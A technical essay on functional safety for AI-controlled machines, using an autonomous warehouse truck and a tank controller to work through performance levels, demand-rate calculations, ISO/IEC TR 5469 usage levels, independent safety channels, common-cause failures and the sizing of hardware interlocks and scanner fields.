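An injury is serious if it is normally irreversible. Exposure is frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or if they spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. A loaded truck can kill, and we assume that someone crosses its path every few minutes. The truck travels at 2 metres per second in a 3-metre aisle, so an alert person can usually step aside. Serious injury, frequent exposure and possible avoidance give PL d, which corresponds to SIL 2. The guillotine needs PL e because its blade drops too fast for the operator to pull a hand away.

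The choice about avoidance deserves the most scrutiny. Under the 2023 edition, any one of three factors can make avoidance "scarcely possible": how fast the danger arises, how much room people have, and whether they can perceive it. If the company put the truck in a narrow aisle, or if workers could not hear it coming from behind, the stopping function would need PL e. The operating domain should therefore include aisle width. Designers may count only physical means of escape and cannot assume that the planner will steer around the person, because the control system might be what has failed.

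Designers may lower the required level only if the hazardous event is improbable, and then by only one step. DGUV notes that designers should normally assume the event will happen, and must justify and document any other estimate. Hauke and colleagues list software errors among the things that can make such an event more likely. The planner's clean year is weak evidence for lowering the requirement to PL c, because the scanner was preventing collisions at the same time.

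### Writing requirements that people can check

The most important rule is to state safety requirements in quantities, such as speed, distance, force, position or temperature, that someone can check without understanding the AI.

A safety channel can enforce the requirement "the truck does not exceed 0.3 metres per second when anything is within the protective field" by using a scanner to measure distance and a wheel sensor to measure speed. A technician can test this function with a cardboard box and a stopwatch, and the result stays valid when the company retrains the planner, provided that the truck's weight, brakes and top speed stay the same. To enforce the requirement "the truck does not hit people", the channel would have to recognise people, a task that nobody can fully specify. That requirement is also impossible to guarantee, because a person can walk into a stationary truck.

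The drawback is that the truck also slows down for harmless objects. The measurable requirement also isn't equivalent to the original aim, so someone has to argue separately that meeting it keeps people safe. At 0.3 metres per second, a two-tonne truck can still crush a person against a rack, so the truck's stopping function brings it to a standstill.

The requirement must also allow time for the safety system to respond and the truck to stop. Suppose the scanner, safety controller and brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond, and the truck then slows by 1 metre per second every second on wet concrete. From 2 metres per second, it travels 0.8 metres before the brakes act and 2 metres while braking. It stops after 2.8 metres and 2.4 seconds, so a protective field of 3 metres is just long enough.

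These figures also show that the truck can hit someone even when the safety function works perfectly. If a person steps out from behind a rack 1 metre ahead, the truck will hit them at about 1.9 metres per second. A requirement that said only "does not hit people" would have hidden this problem. The engineers could add a second requirement, that the truck does not exceed 0.5 metres per second within 3 metres of an opening between racks, so that it would stop in about a third of a metre.

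According to DGUV, the 2023 edition requires designers to define each safety function in detail. The main items for the truck might look like this, with assumed values:

| Item | The truck's stopping function |
|---|---|
| Triggering event | An object enters the protective field, up to 3 m ahead |
| Reaction | Cut the drive power and apply the spring brakes |
| Safe state | Standing still without drive power |
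| Response time | At most 2.4 s from 2 m/s on wet concrete |
| Required level | PL d |
| Operating modes | All automatic driving, including after a remote restart |
| Loss of power | Springs apply the brakes |
| Demand rate | Up to ten an hour |
| Priority | Holding a raised load takes precedence over other hydraulic functions |
| Restart | After the field has been clear for 2 s; after a jam, only when someone beside the truck presses reset |

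Someone should review this specification before design work begins, because a mistake in it would carry into every later step. Hauke and colleagues also advise keeping each function local. To do this, the designer asks where the person is, which movements endanger them there and which device triggers the stop. Every part in a function adds its own failure rate, so a function that protects people in the aisle ahead should not include the fork motor, for example.

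### Safe states that are not safe

A condition that is safe in one situation may be dangerous in another. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft on the runway, are dangerous in flight, so a protective function kept them locked until switches detected weight on the wheels. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches did not respond. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power. With the reversers still locked, this drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

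One protective reaction can disable another. In a 2013 aircraft battery incident, valves should have opened to direct smoke out of the aircraft, but they could not because the battery fault had shut down the unit that powered them.

Designers should therefore check the truck's safe state in every place and situation within the operating domain. Stopping under a fire door may keep it from closing, and stopping across an emergency exit may trap people. The company could fix the first problem with a route that avoids the door, or with a rule that the planner may not send the truck into the doorway until the far side is clear. The rule depends on the planner, so it cannot be the only protection.

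### How demands determine the required level

The risk graph in ISO 13849-1 covers only safety functions with more than one demand a year. The truck's stop at the dock edge has fewer demands than that, so engineers have to assess it under IEC 61508 instead, by dividing the tolerable accident rate by the demand rate.

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, uses the example of a storage tank whose control system may open a valve by mistake and overfill it. Suppose an AI controller fills such a tank and causes a dangerous rise in level once every five years (0.2 demands a year), and a separate safety function must then shut the inlet. If the company tolerates one overflow in 10,000 years, the safety function's allowed probability of failure on demand is 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, which falls within SIL 3.

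Engineers can convert this probability into a failure rate using the formula PFD = λT/2 from HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, where λ is the rate of dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a hidden failure lasts, on average, for half the interval between tests. With a test every year, the shut-off function is allowed to fail dangerously once in 1,000 years.

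Now suppose an update makes the AI controller more efficient but also makes it fill the tank closer to the limit, causing two dangerous rises a year. Multiplying demands by PFD gives 2 × 0.0005 = 0.001 overflows a year, or one in 1,000 years. Accidents are about ten times as frequent because there are ten times as many demands.

Ten is an upper limit. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, explains that accidents cannot happen more often than the safety function fails. For a single channel, he gives the accident rate as

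H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2)),

where D is the demand rate. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* attributes the same equation to an IEC technical report. For the tank with yearly tests, it gives the following results.

| Demands a year | Simple multiplication | King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | one overflow in 10,000 years | one in 10,500 years |
| 2 | one in 1,000 years | one in 1,600 years |
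| 20 | one in 100 years | one in 1,000 years |

With yearly tests, the update therefore multiplies the accident rate by 6.6. If the shut-off function failed twelve times as often but were tested monthly, its PFD would be the same, and the update would multiply the accident rate by 9.6. Either way, the plant no longer meets its target.

The update also moves the shut-off function into high-demand mode, which begins above one demand a year. According to a teaching document from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the standards do not clearly justify this boundary. In high-demand mode, engineers instead compare the function's own failure rate with the tolerable accident rate. The tank's target of one overflow in 10,000 years allows about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is SIL 3. The existing function fails about ten times as often, so by this measure it reaches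 only SIL 2.

If the engineers had kept to the low-demand method, they would have calculated a PFD of 0.00005, which is SIL 4. King shows the same effect in a gas plant whose designers expected few demands until the operators estimated 22 a year. The low-demand calculation gave SIL 2, but SIL 1 was enough. However, *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) points out that the process industry's standard, IEC 61511, permits either measure in high-demand mode without explaining how to choose.

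The company could respond to the update by testing the shut-off function ten times as often, about every five weeks. That would restore the original accident rate, but Lundteigen and colleagues caution that frequent tests disrupt the plant and wear out the equipment. The company could also install a better shut-off function or reject the update. Somebody has to notice the change before the company can do any of these. Two demands within a year should be enough to prompt an investigation, since the chance of that many was less than 2% at the old rate.

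An AI controller can cause demands on a safety function indirectly. Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe a laser cutter that learns how to lift finished parts out of the metal sheet. When a lift fails, workers open the guard to clear the blockage. A worse lifting strategy therefore leads to more demands on the guard, even if the laser behaves as before.

The truck's stopping function acts several times an hour, so the accident rate is already close to the limit set by the function's own failures. More frequent demands would hardly raise the accident rate in this calculation, although they would wear out the brakes sooner.

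### Counting the AI controller as protection

Analysts sometimes count the AI controller both as the source of demands and as a protection against them. Suppose they argue that it also watches the tank level and would correct nine out of ten dangerous rises. Only one rise in ten would then reach the safety function, and the allowed PFD would increase from 0.0005 to 0.005, which is SIL 2. But the dangerous rises happen because the AI controller misjudged the level, so it may well fail to notice them. If it corrects none, the tank will overflow once in 1,000 years instead of once in 10,000.

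A shared sensor causes a similar error. According to the IEC text reproduced by Omron, multiplying demands by PFD is valid only if the safety function is sufficiently independent of the control system. If both measure the level with the same float, a stuck float can make the AI controller overfill the tank and prevent the safety function from detecting the overfill. A float that sticks once in 100 years could then cause an overflow once in 100 years, whatever PFD the engineers calculated for the rest of the function.

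IEC 61508 also limits how rarely a company can assume that a control system will place demands on the shut-off function. Unless the system's developers followed the standard, the company may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years of continuous operation. The company has to design the shut-off function for at least that rate of demands, however well the AI controller performs.

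## Separating the AI from the safety functions

The calculations for the tank treat the AI controller purely as a source of demands on the safety function. This is correct only if the controller has no part in that function. Designers therefore have to decide early which functions the AI controller may perform. For each one, they can ask what would happen if the controller performed it as badly as possible at the worst possible moment. The controller may perform the function if other parts of the machine would still prevent a serious injury.

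The truck's planner may choose the route, the order of jobs and any speed below the enforced limits. A bad choice wastes time or makes the scanner stop the truck. The planner must not change the size of the protective field, release the brakes after a jam, or overrule the scanner, even if the cameras show only a strip of plastic wrap. It also must not edit the map if the safety controller uses that map to find the openings between racks where the truck has to slow down.

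This advice dates back to at least 2020. Becker and colleagues note that an ISO/IEC overview of trustworthy AI from that year covers AI machines but refers only to classic devices, such as light barriers, for safety-critical functions. The broader ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps to design safety functions, so it needs a way to tell these uses apart.

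### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts AI into six usage levels by its role in relation to the safety function. The examples in this table are invented for the warehouse.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions | A network decides whether the object ahead is a person and whether to brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the scanner's diagnostic data |
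| B1 | Helps to develop the safety system, with automatic decisions | A program chooses and writes the safety controller's settings |
| B2 | Helps to develop the safety system, without automatic decisions | A program suggests test cases to the engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A planner may head for the dock edge more often after an update |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Other equipment keeps the planner's demands within the assumed rate |

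The other scale sorts technology into three classes. As Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) summarise them in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, engineers can use existing techniques to develop and review class I technology fully, class II partly and class III not at all. A small decision tree that reviewers can read line by line might belong to class I, while a large neural network that steers by camera would probably belong to class III.

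Together, the two scales give a procedure:

1. Decide the usage level from the design of the machine.
2. At level D, apply the existing functional safety standards to the safety function. The class of the AI doesn't matter.
3. At any other level, decide the technology class. For class I, apply the existing standards to the AI itself.
4. For class II, choose the properties that the AI must have, and set acceptance criteria for each stage of building and running it.
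5. For class III, change the technology or give it a different role.

Designers can rarely change the class of the technology they need, but they can change its usage level. In the comparison by Mattiuzzo and colleagues, a learning program that navigates and sets the vehicle's speed is at level A1, while one that only navigates is at level C or D.

Level D requires control of the AI's behaviour as well as segregation. A planner that is completely separate from the edge sensor can still cause more falls from the dock by approaching the edge more often. Such a planner fits level C better until something outside it limits those approaches, such as a gate that opens only for loading.

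André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the German accident insurers' research institute, criticised both of TR 5469's scales in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, which appeared while the report was still a draft. They objected that the usage levels do not account for how much risk the whole machine poses, and that the technology classes depend only on how well a technology fits the existing standards, although TR 5469 exists because those standards do not cover AI. Both objections seem right insofar as the classification cannot replace a risk assessment. The truck's stopping function needs PL d because of the injuries it prevents, whatever the planner's usage level.

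Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, concludes that the considerations in TR 5469 do not, as they stand, apply to an AI controller whose commands affect what it senses next. TR 5469 describes an AI component as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it to produce, for example, a prediction. Ladkin contrasts this with an experimental NASA fighter aircraft in which a neural network modified the commands to the control surfaces and the aircraft's resulting motion fed back to the controller. The truck's planner also outputs commands, so this gap would matter if the company wanted to put the planner inside a safety function. It matters much less at level D, where the safety argument does not depend on how the planner works.

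TR 5469 contains no requirements, although Ladkin observes that courts treat such documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain some. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, as it is titled, is a technical specification in three parts. Part 1 sets requirements for use alongside the functional safety standards, and its scope again includes conventional safety functions around AI. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. The project for Part 1 dates from May 2024, and the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still list the specification as a committee draft, so there is no published version to comply with yet.

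### Four arrangements

The truck uses the simplest arrangement, with the AI outside the safety function. The scanner, safety controller and brakes would work the same way if a person or a much worse planner were driving. The company can therefore retrain the planner every month without having to prove again that the stopping function works, but it has to pay for a second set of sensors and accept some needless stops. The arrangement also works only if a simple sensor can detect the hazard.

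Alternatively, the AI may propose each action and a checker allow or block it. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, call this active-monitor parallel design. In the truck, the checker might calculate whether the proposed speed would let the truck stop within the clear distance ahead, and block the command if not. The truck could then drive faster in open areas than a fixed rule would permit. But a blocked command leaves the machine with no command to follow, so this arrangement suits machines that can simply stop, while others also need a fallback controller.

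A good checker can be hard to build. If it receives only the planner's output, it has to assess a command such as "turn left at 1 metre per second" without any information about what is on the left. Checking only the inputs requires engineers to know how the planner will respond to them, and nobody knows that for a learned planner. Fenn and colleagues describe another variant, in which a separate sensor checks for conditions known to impair the AI. For example, a light meter could stop the truck from driving by camera when the aisle gets too dark. This works only for causes of poor performance that the engineers already understand.

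In a third arrangement, the AI can only make the machine more cautious. Suppose a neural network estimates how slippery the floor is. The safety controller always uses a protective field of at least 3 metres, the distance for wet concrete, and the network can lengthen it to 4 metres if it detects oil. If the network fails, the truck still has a field of at least 3 metres.

The same network becomes dangerous if it is also allowed to shorten the field. If the truck slows by 2 metres per second every second on dry concrete, it needs only 1.8 metres to stop there. If the network mistakes a wet floor for a dry one and shortens the field to that length, the truck will still be moving at about 1.4 metres per second when it reaches a person at the edge of the field. A proposal from the car industry would guard against this by switching to a worst-case value whenever the AI reports high uncertainty.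 Fenn and colleagues point out that this fails when the AI is wrong and confident. They also consider it incompatible with an aviation rule that requires safety margins for unforeseen conditions.

One-way caution makes the truck slow down more often, and braking hard with a raised load can itself do harm. The company also can't lower the required level of the stopping function on the grounds that the network usually adds a margin.

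Finally, the AI can serve as one of two channels, either of which can stop the truck. A scanner that sweeps a plane near the floor will miss a pipe sticking out of a rack at head height, but the AI may detect it on camera. If both channels can detect a danger, both must fail before anyone gets hurt. However, a false alarm from either channel also stops the truck. And since only the AI can detect the pipe, the company would have to justify using AI in a safety function before claiming any reduction in that risk.

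Two channels do not always provide redundancy. Fenn and colleagues discuss a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which neural networks handle most situations and a lookup table handles those where the networks perform poorly. Only one channel handles each situation, so if either channel fails, the aircraft loses protection in the situations that channel covers. Fenn and colleagues therefore treat the design as a single channel, every part of which must meet the full requirement. The design's benefit is that the networks need less memory and power than a complete table.

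### Testing for independence

Each arrangement relies on some part of the machine still working when the AI fails. A block diagram may show this part in a separate box even when it shares a cable or program with the AI. Designers can look for such links one at a time.

They can start with the sensors by covering or disconnecting each one and checking whether this affects both the AI and the safety channel. A shared sensor is most dangerous when one fault can both create the danger and hide it, like the stuck float in the tank. Some researchers cited by Fenn and colleagues favour sharing sensors because the main system will have better perception than any monitor. That may be true of recognising objects, but the truck's safety channel only has to measure distance.

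Shared input processing is easier to overlook. Suppose one program cleans up the scanner's data, removing reflections from dust, and passes the result to both the planner and a checker. If the program mistakes a worker's leg for dust, neither the planner nor the checker will detect the leg. Developers may be tempted to share such a program because the checker needs some of the same preparatory steps as the AI, such as range checks and the handling of missing values.

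Fenn and colleagues show why this undermines the safety argument. Civil aviation assigns each part a development assurance level (DAL), from E up to A, which determines how rigorous its development must be. A monitor might need DAL A, while the AI function it checks needs only DAL C. If the monitor receives data that the AI's own software has processed, a mistake in that DAL C software can make the monitor fail. Designers can then either give the AI function and the monitor the same level, which defeats the purpose of a more trustworthy monitor, or raise the entire AI function to DAL A, which they were trying to avoid.

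The solution is to move the boundary so that either the monitor reads the raw data itself or a separate program developed to DAL A checks and conditions the inputs for both the monitor and the AI. Processing that only the AI uses, such as scaling numbers for a neural network, can stay at the lower level. In the truck, the filter that removes dust would need PL d if the checker depended on it.

A technician can test the power supply by switching off the planner's supply and then the safety channel's. The truck should stop safely when the safety channel loses power. Separate fuses are not enough if a surge from the charger can damage both circuits.

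A program that overwrites memory or overheats the processor can disrupt other programs on the same computer. Running the safety functions on a separate controller avoids this problem. If the AI and a safety function must share a processor, the mechanism that keeps them apart has to meet the safety level required of that function.

Channels that share no data can still affect each other through timing. The technician can run the planner's computer at full load and check whether the stopping function still responds within 0.4 seconds. A checker also has to compare each command with an up-to-date picture of the surroundings. Fenn and colleagues warn that a fast AI function can get out of sync with its monitor. If the checker's picture is 0.2 seconds old, a truck at full speed is 0.4 metres closer to the person than the picture shows.

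Designers should list everything that the planner's computer can send to the safety controller over the network. The planner may read the scanner's status, but it should have no way to alter the protective field, load new software or acknowledge a fault. The same limits should apply to an outsider who takes control of the planner's computer. A connection that can physically carry data in only one direction gives stronger protection than a password on the settings page.

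The safety channel must have final authority over the actuators. The technician can test this by having the planner demand full speed, putting a box in the protective field, and checking that the truck stops and stays stopped. In March 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Ladkin recounts that the sensors detected her but the software kept reclassifying her. The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had installed an automatic braking system, but it was switched off so that Uber's own system could handle the braking, and Uber's system braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. Volvo's system might not have saved her, but without it the car had no automatic protection separate from Uber's software.

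The design team can also be a shared cause of failure, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with students showed. If the same engineer assumes dry concrete when setting both the planner's braking distance and the scanner's field, separate hardware will not help. Each team can write down its assumptions about the floor, the load and the people, and someone else can look for assumptions that appear on both lists.

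Training data create the same problem for learned channels, since two networks trained on similar images may fail on the same inputs. Designers should therefore compare where each network's images came from and who labelled them, then test both networks on the same difficult cases to see whether they both fail on the same ones.

### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose two channels each fail in one demand out of 10,000, and the truck stops if either one works. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.0001 × 0.0001, or once in 100 million demands.

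Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a torn sack whose dust covers the camera and the scanner. Both channels then fail from a shared cause with probability 0.05 × 0.0001, or once in 200,000 demands. The remaining 95% of failures coincide only about once in 110 million demands, so they hardly affect the total. The pair therefore fails about 500 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently.

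| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| none | once in 100 million demands |
| 0.1% | once in 9.1 million |
| 1% | once in 990,000 |
| 5% | once in 200,000 |
| 10% | once in 100,000 |
| all | once in 10,000 |

A third channel would not help if the same dust covered all three. Making each channel ten times as reliable would make joint failures ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer if the two channels were independent.

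The same arithmetic limits what an AI channel can contribute. Suppose the scanner fails once in 10,000 demands, the camera network misses one person in a hundred, and 5% of the scanner's failures also disable the network. Both then fail together about once in 170,000 demands. Although the network fails a hundred times as often as the scanner, the pair is almost as reliable as two channels that each match the scanner, because the shared cause accounts for most joint failures in both cases. A company that wants to improve this arrangement should spend money on keeping dust off the sensors before paying for a more accurate network.

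The 5% is an assumption. ISO 13849-1 has a checklist of measures against common-cause failures, including separation, diversity and surge protection, and a two-channel design must score at least 65 points out of 100. The checklist deals mainly with hardware. For two learned channels, the fraction of failures they share could be far higher than 5%, and only testing both on the same difficult cases can give a rough estimate of it.

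### Dividing an integrity level

Carmakers use a formal rule for sharing a safety requirement between two parts. ISO 26262 grades safety goals by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A up to D, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the requirements derived from a goal inherit its level. An element below ASIL A is labelled QM, for quality management, and needs no safety management.

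Decomposition lets designers replace one requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels. An ASIL D requirement can become B and B, C and A, or D and QM. An ASIL C requirement can become B and A, or C and QM. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two new levels always add up to the original.

The rule applies only if each part can meet the safety goal alone and the parts are sufficiently independent. Engineers must still integrate and test the combination at the original level, and the targets for random hardware failures do not change. A car with a simple ASIL D braking channel and a QM planner can meet these conditions if the braking channel does not depend on the planner.

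Designers misuse decomposition when they apply it to consecutive steps of a function. If a network detects the obstacle and a separate computer applies the brakes, neither can prevent a collision without the other, so both need the function's full ASIL. It is also a mistake to rate a network QM because an ASIL D checker monitors it if the checker can't detect some of the network's dangerous errors. The car then has only QM protection against those errors. Two ASIL B networks trained on the same images may not be independent, as decomposition requires, even if different suppliers built them.

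Aviation practice relaxes the requirements on the AI less. Fenn and colleagues report that when a monitor and its fallback have to meet DAL A, the AI function needs at least DAL C, and there is no agreed way to demonstrate this for a learned function. The monitor must also detect every failure condition of the AI under all operating conditions, and no failure of the AI may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think separation can meet this last requirement, but doubt that anyone can meet the other two. If designers have already lowered the AI's level because of a backup elsewhere in the aircraft, they can't lower it again because of the monitor.

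### Hydrogen leaks and advice to plant operators

Flehmig and colleagues apply separation to the transfer of compressed hydrogen from shore to ship. Hydrogen burns at concentrations from 4% to 75% in air. In their proposed design, an emergency shutdown with its own sensors and conventional logic closes the valves and stops the pumps when the concentration reaches 4%. The AI receives copies of the sensor readings and forecasts how a leak will spread, so that operators can reduce the flow or increase ventilation before a shutdown is necessary. The AI only recommends actions, and the researchers classify it as usage level D.

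Sharing sensors does little damage here because the AI doesn't control the flow of hydrogen. A faulty sensor might mislead the AI and delay the shutdown, but it would not make the AI cause a leak.

To make the forecast, seven small neural networks first estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of readings. A statistical model then predicts the concentration at each place, with a margin of uncertainty. The researchers trained and tested both on 22 experiments and 10 simulations of hydrogen released in a channel 5.8 metres long. The average error in concentration was 1.8 percentage points when the model was given the true size of the leak, and 2.5 points when it used the networks' estimate.

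An error of 2.5 points is large next to a limit of 4%. The forecast may be useful as an early warning, but these results do not support using it to decide when to shut down. The networks also made some of their largest errors on large leaks, which had few examples. Nobody has tested the system on a ship, and the researchers say the model would need retraining for a real compartment.

The level D label fits the automatic shutdown. It is less certain to fit the manual one, because a reassuring forecast might persuade operators to wait. The researchers recommend training operators to treat uncertain forecasts cautiously, so the manual protection depends on how well they are trained.

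Language models could advise operators on many matters besides gas leaks. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, proposes a way to evaluate such advice. It assesses the recommended action separately from the diagnosis, because a model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor but recommend a dangerous response.

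The model has to submit its advice as a structured record. Fixed rules and a simulation, with no second language model as the main judge, then check the following points:

- The record is complete and fits the description of the plant.
- The evidence is valid and up to date.
- The advice addresses the relevant hazard, or passes the decision to someone else.
- The model has the authority to propose the action, and plant procedures permit it.
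- The action has no unacceptable physical consequences within a set period.

If the advice fails any of these checks, it receives no overall score, so a clear explanation or an efficient solution cannot compensate for a dangerous action. Advice to hold, verify or ask a supervisor can pass. In one distillation-column case, the model lacks the authority to act, and the correct response is to refer the problem to someone who has it. A claim in the model's advice that the situation requires such authority does not give the model that authority.

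Misra and colleagues provide descriptions of two plants, a reactor and a distillation column, and report no results for any model. Their checks take place before deployment and do not protect a running plant. Even a perfect score would have the limits of any test result, and it would depend on how well the engineers had described the plant. If an operator followed bad advice from a model, the separate shutdown system would still have to prevent the accident.

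### Slow machines and needless stops

The main objection to separation is that it wastes much of what the AI can do. A planner may recognise that an obstacle is only a strip of plastic wrap, but the scanner stops the truck anyway. Suppose a truck makes ten needless stops an hour and loses ten seconds each time. It also passes forty openings an hour and covers the last 3 metres before each one at 0.5 metres per second instead of 2, which adds 4.5 seconds per opening. The truck then loses nearly 8% of its working time, and the company needs about four more trucks to move the same number of pallets. The delays also tempt staff to disable the scanner.

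Much of this loss is avoidable without giving the AI any part in the safety function. The safety controller can set the length of the protective field from the speed that a wheel sensor measures. At 1 metre per second, the truck needs only 0.9 metres to stop, compared with 2.8 metres at full speed. The truck can therefore pass close to people without triggering the scanner if the planner slows it early enough. Otherwise, the scanner stops it. A planner that better predicts where people will walk causes fewer of these stops, so the company still benefits from a better AI controller. Similarly, the hydrogen forecast is meant to prevent costly shutdowns while leaving the shutdown system unchanged.

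This reply works less well for fast machines in crowded places. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 75 metres to stop if it slows by 6 metres per second every second, not counting reaction time. A simple distance sensor with a field that long would trigger the brakes for ordinary traffic on almost any busy road. The car would have to distinguish a stationary vehicle from one that is moving away, and a person at the roadside from a signpost. For some of those tasks, engineers have no simple sensor to replace the AI.

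## Hardware interlocks and protective devices

At warehouse speeds, a simple distance sensor can detect most people in time. The rest of the safety channel has to turn the sensor's signal into a stop that the planner cannot prevent.

### One stop, from scanner to brakes

For the rest of this example, the company has limited the truck to 1.5 metres per second and fitted quicker brakes, so the safety channel responds in 0.3 seconds instead of 0.4. These figures, like the truck's others, are assumed. The planner has set full speed along an aisle when a worker steps out from between two racks.

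The safety laser scanner sends out pulses of infrared light using a rotating mirror and times their return. Light takes 20 billionths of a second to reach an object 3 metres away and come back. When two successive sweeps find something inside the protective field, the scanner switches off its two output wires. This takes 0.08 seconds.

Each wire carries 24 volts as long as the field is clear, and the truck needs this continuous signal to keep moving. Engineers call this de-energising to trip. A cut cable or a failed power supply therefore stops the truck, just as a person in the field does. If the scanner had to send a signal to stop the truck, a broken wire could go unnoticed until somebody was in the way.

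The safety controller's two processors both read the wires and compare results. Either can stop the truck alone, and both do so if they disagree. The controller adds 0.02 seconds to the response time. A crushed cable could connect an output wire to a 24-volt supply and keep that wire on. To detect this, the scanner switches off each wire at a different time for a fraction of a millisecond and checks that only that wire's voltage drops. These gaps are too short for the controller to treat as a stop signal.

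It then switches off two inputs on the motor drive, which triggers a function called safe torque off (STO). The drive turns the battery's direct current into alternating current by switching six transistors in a precise sequence. STO removes the supply from the circuits that operate these transistors, so the drive still receives the planner's speed command but can no longer carry it out. Even a transistor that fails as a permanent short circuit cannot keep the motor turning, because the motor needs the whole switching sequence to turn. This step takes another 0.02 seconds.

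Safe torque off (STO) alone would leave the truck rolling, so the controller also cuts the current to the electromagnets that hold the brakes open. Springs close the brakes 0.18 seconds later, and this delay takes up more than half of the 0.3 seconds.

Some machines use two relays in series instead of safe torque off (STO). The controller has to check after every stop that both relays have opened, and prevent a restart if either has not. Otherwise one relay could stay welded shut unnoticed for years, and if the second also welded, neither could cut power to the motor.

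STO also leaves the motor connected to the battery, so it does not protect a technician working on the wiring. An abrupt stop can be dangerous too, for instance with a tall load. In that case the drive can first brake the motor under control, and STO follows after a set time. During this braking, the safety controller has to monitor the speed and apply the spring brakes at once if the speed does not fall quickly enough. De-energising is the wrong choice for a crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet, because a power cut would drop the load.

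### Choosing a device

The choice of device depends mainly on whether people need to enter the danger zone and whether the danger ends before they can reach it.

A fixed barrier is best where nobody needs access, because it works whatever the software does. Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe a farm machine on which a learned program identifies weeds from camera images and selects where to spray herbicide. A cab with a filter or overpressure system protects the driver from the spray, even if the program wrongly classifies the whole field as weeds.

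A mechanical stop suits a movement that must never pass a certain point. A steel beam along the dock edge would stop the truck without a sensor, but it has to absorb the truck's energy, which is 2,250 joules at full speed. If the beam bends by 10 centimetres, the average force is 22,500 newtons, a little more than the loaded truck's weight, and the pallet would probably slide off. The beam is therefore a good last defence if the edge sensor fails, but it should not replace the sensor.

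Light curtains suit places that people or goods enter often. A row of infrared beams crosses the opening, and the machine stops when something interrupts one. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective devices, assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so a person can walk 0.8 metres towards a pallet-wrapping machine that takes 0.5 seconds to stop. For a curtain that detects objects 3 centimetres thick, the standard adds about 0.13 metres because a hand can reach through before the curtain responds. The curtain must therefore stand at least 0.93 metres from the danger. A light curtain does not hold back flying parts. If pallets have to pass through, extra sensors must briefly suspend the curtain for each one, and a person walking close beside the pallet might slip through.

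If the same machine took 5 seconds to stop, the curtain would have to stand more than 8 metres away. A door with guard locking would then be better. A spring pushes a bolt into the door, and an electromagnet withdraws it only after a sensor detects that the machine has stopped. A power failure leaves the door locked, so anyone inside needs a release handle that works without power. A simple door switch, which stops the machine when the door opens, is enough if the machine stops before anyone can reach the moving parts.

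A safety laser scanner suits a danger zone that moves or changes shape. The truck needs one because a fence or light curtain cannot travel along the aisle ahead of the truck.

Speed and force limiters reduce the harm if contact happens anyway. Where the truck must travel slower than its gearing allows, the safety controller can compare the wheel speed with the local limit and trigger STO when the truck exceeds it. Force limiters, such as a slipping clutch or a hydraulic relief valve, suit machines that people touch in normal work. They do little for the truck, because the danger comes more from its two tonnes of moving mass than from the motor's force. A soft bumper that triggers the brakes on contact would have to compress by 1.58 metres at full speed but only 14 centimetres at 0.3 metres per second, so bumpers suit slow machines.

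An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger, reaches the button and presses it. If that takes two seconds, the truck travels 3 metres before it begins to respond, so designers cannot count the button as a substitute for the scanner. The button is still useful for events that no sensor covers, such as a fire or a fork caught in a rack. It should override every other command, and releasing the button must not restart the truck.

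### How far ahead the scanner must detect a person

At 1.5 metres per second, the truck rolls 0.45 metres before the brakes act and another 1.13 metres as it decelerates at 1 metre per second squared. It stops after 1.58 metres and 1.8 seconds. An allowance of 0.2 metres for scanner measurement error brings the total to 1.78 metres.

A field of 1.78 metres is long enough for a person who stands still. A person who walks towards the truck at 1.6 metres per second until it stops covers another 2.88 metres, so the field would have to be 4.66 metres long. With the shorter field, the truck would still be moving at about 1.2 metres per second when they collided.

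| Truck's speed | Stopping distance plus 0.2 m | Distance the person walks | Field needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.48 m | 1.28 m | 1.76 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.00 m | 2.08 m | 3.08 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.78 m | 2.88 m | 4.66 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.80 m | 3.68 m | 6.48 m |

When the truck is moving at full speed, the 3-metre field in its specification therefore protects a person who stands still but not one who keeps walking towards it. Most people stop when they notice a truck coming, but a worker carrying a tall box may not see it. The company can lengthen the field, which will make the truck stop more often, or slow the truck to about 1 metre per second wherever people walk towards it.

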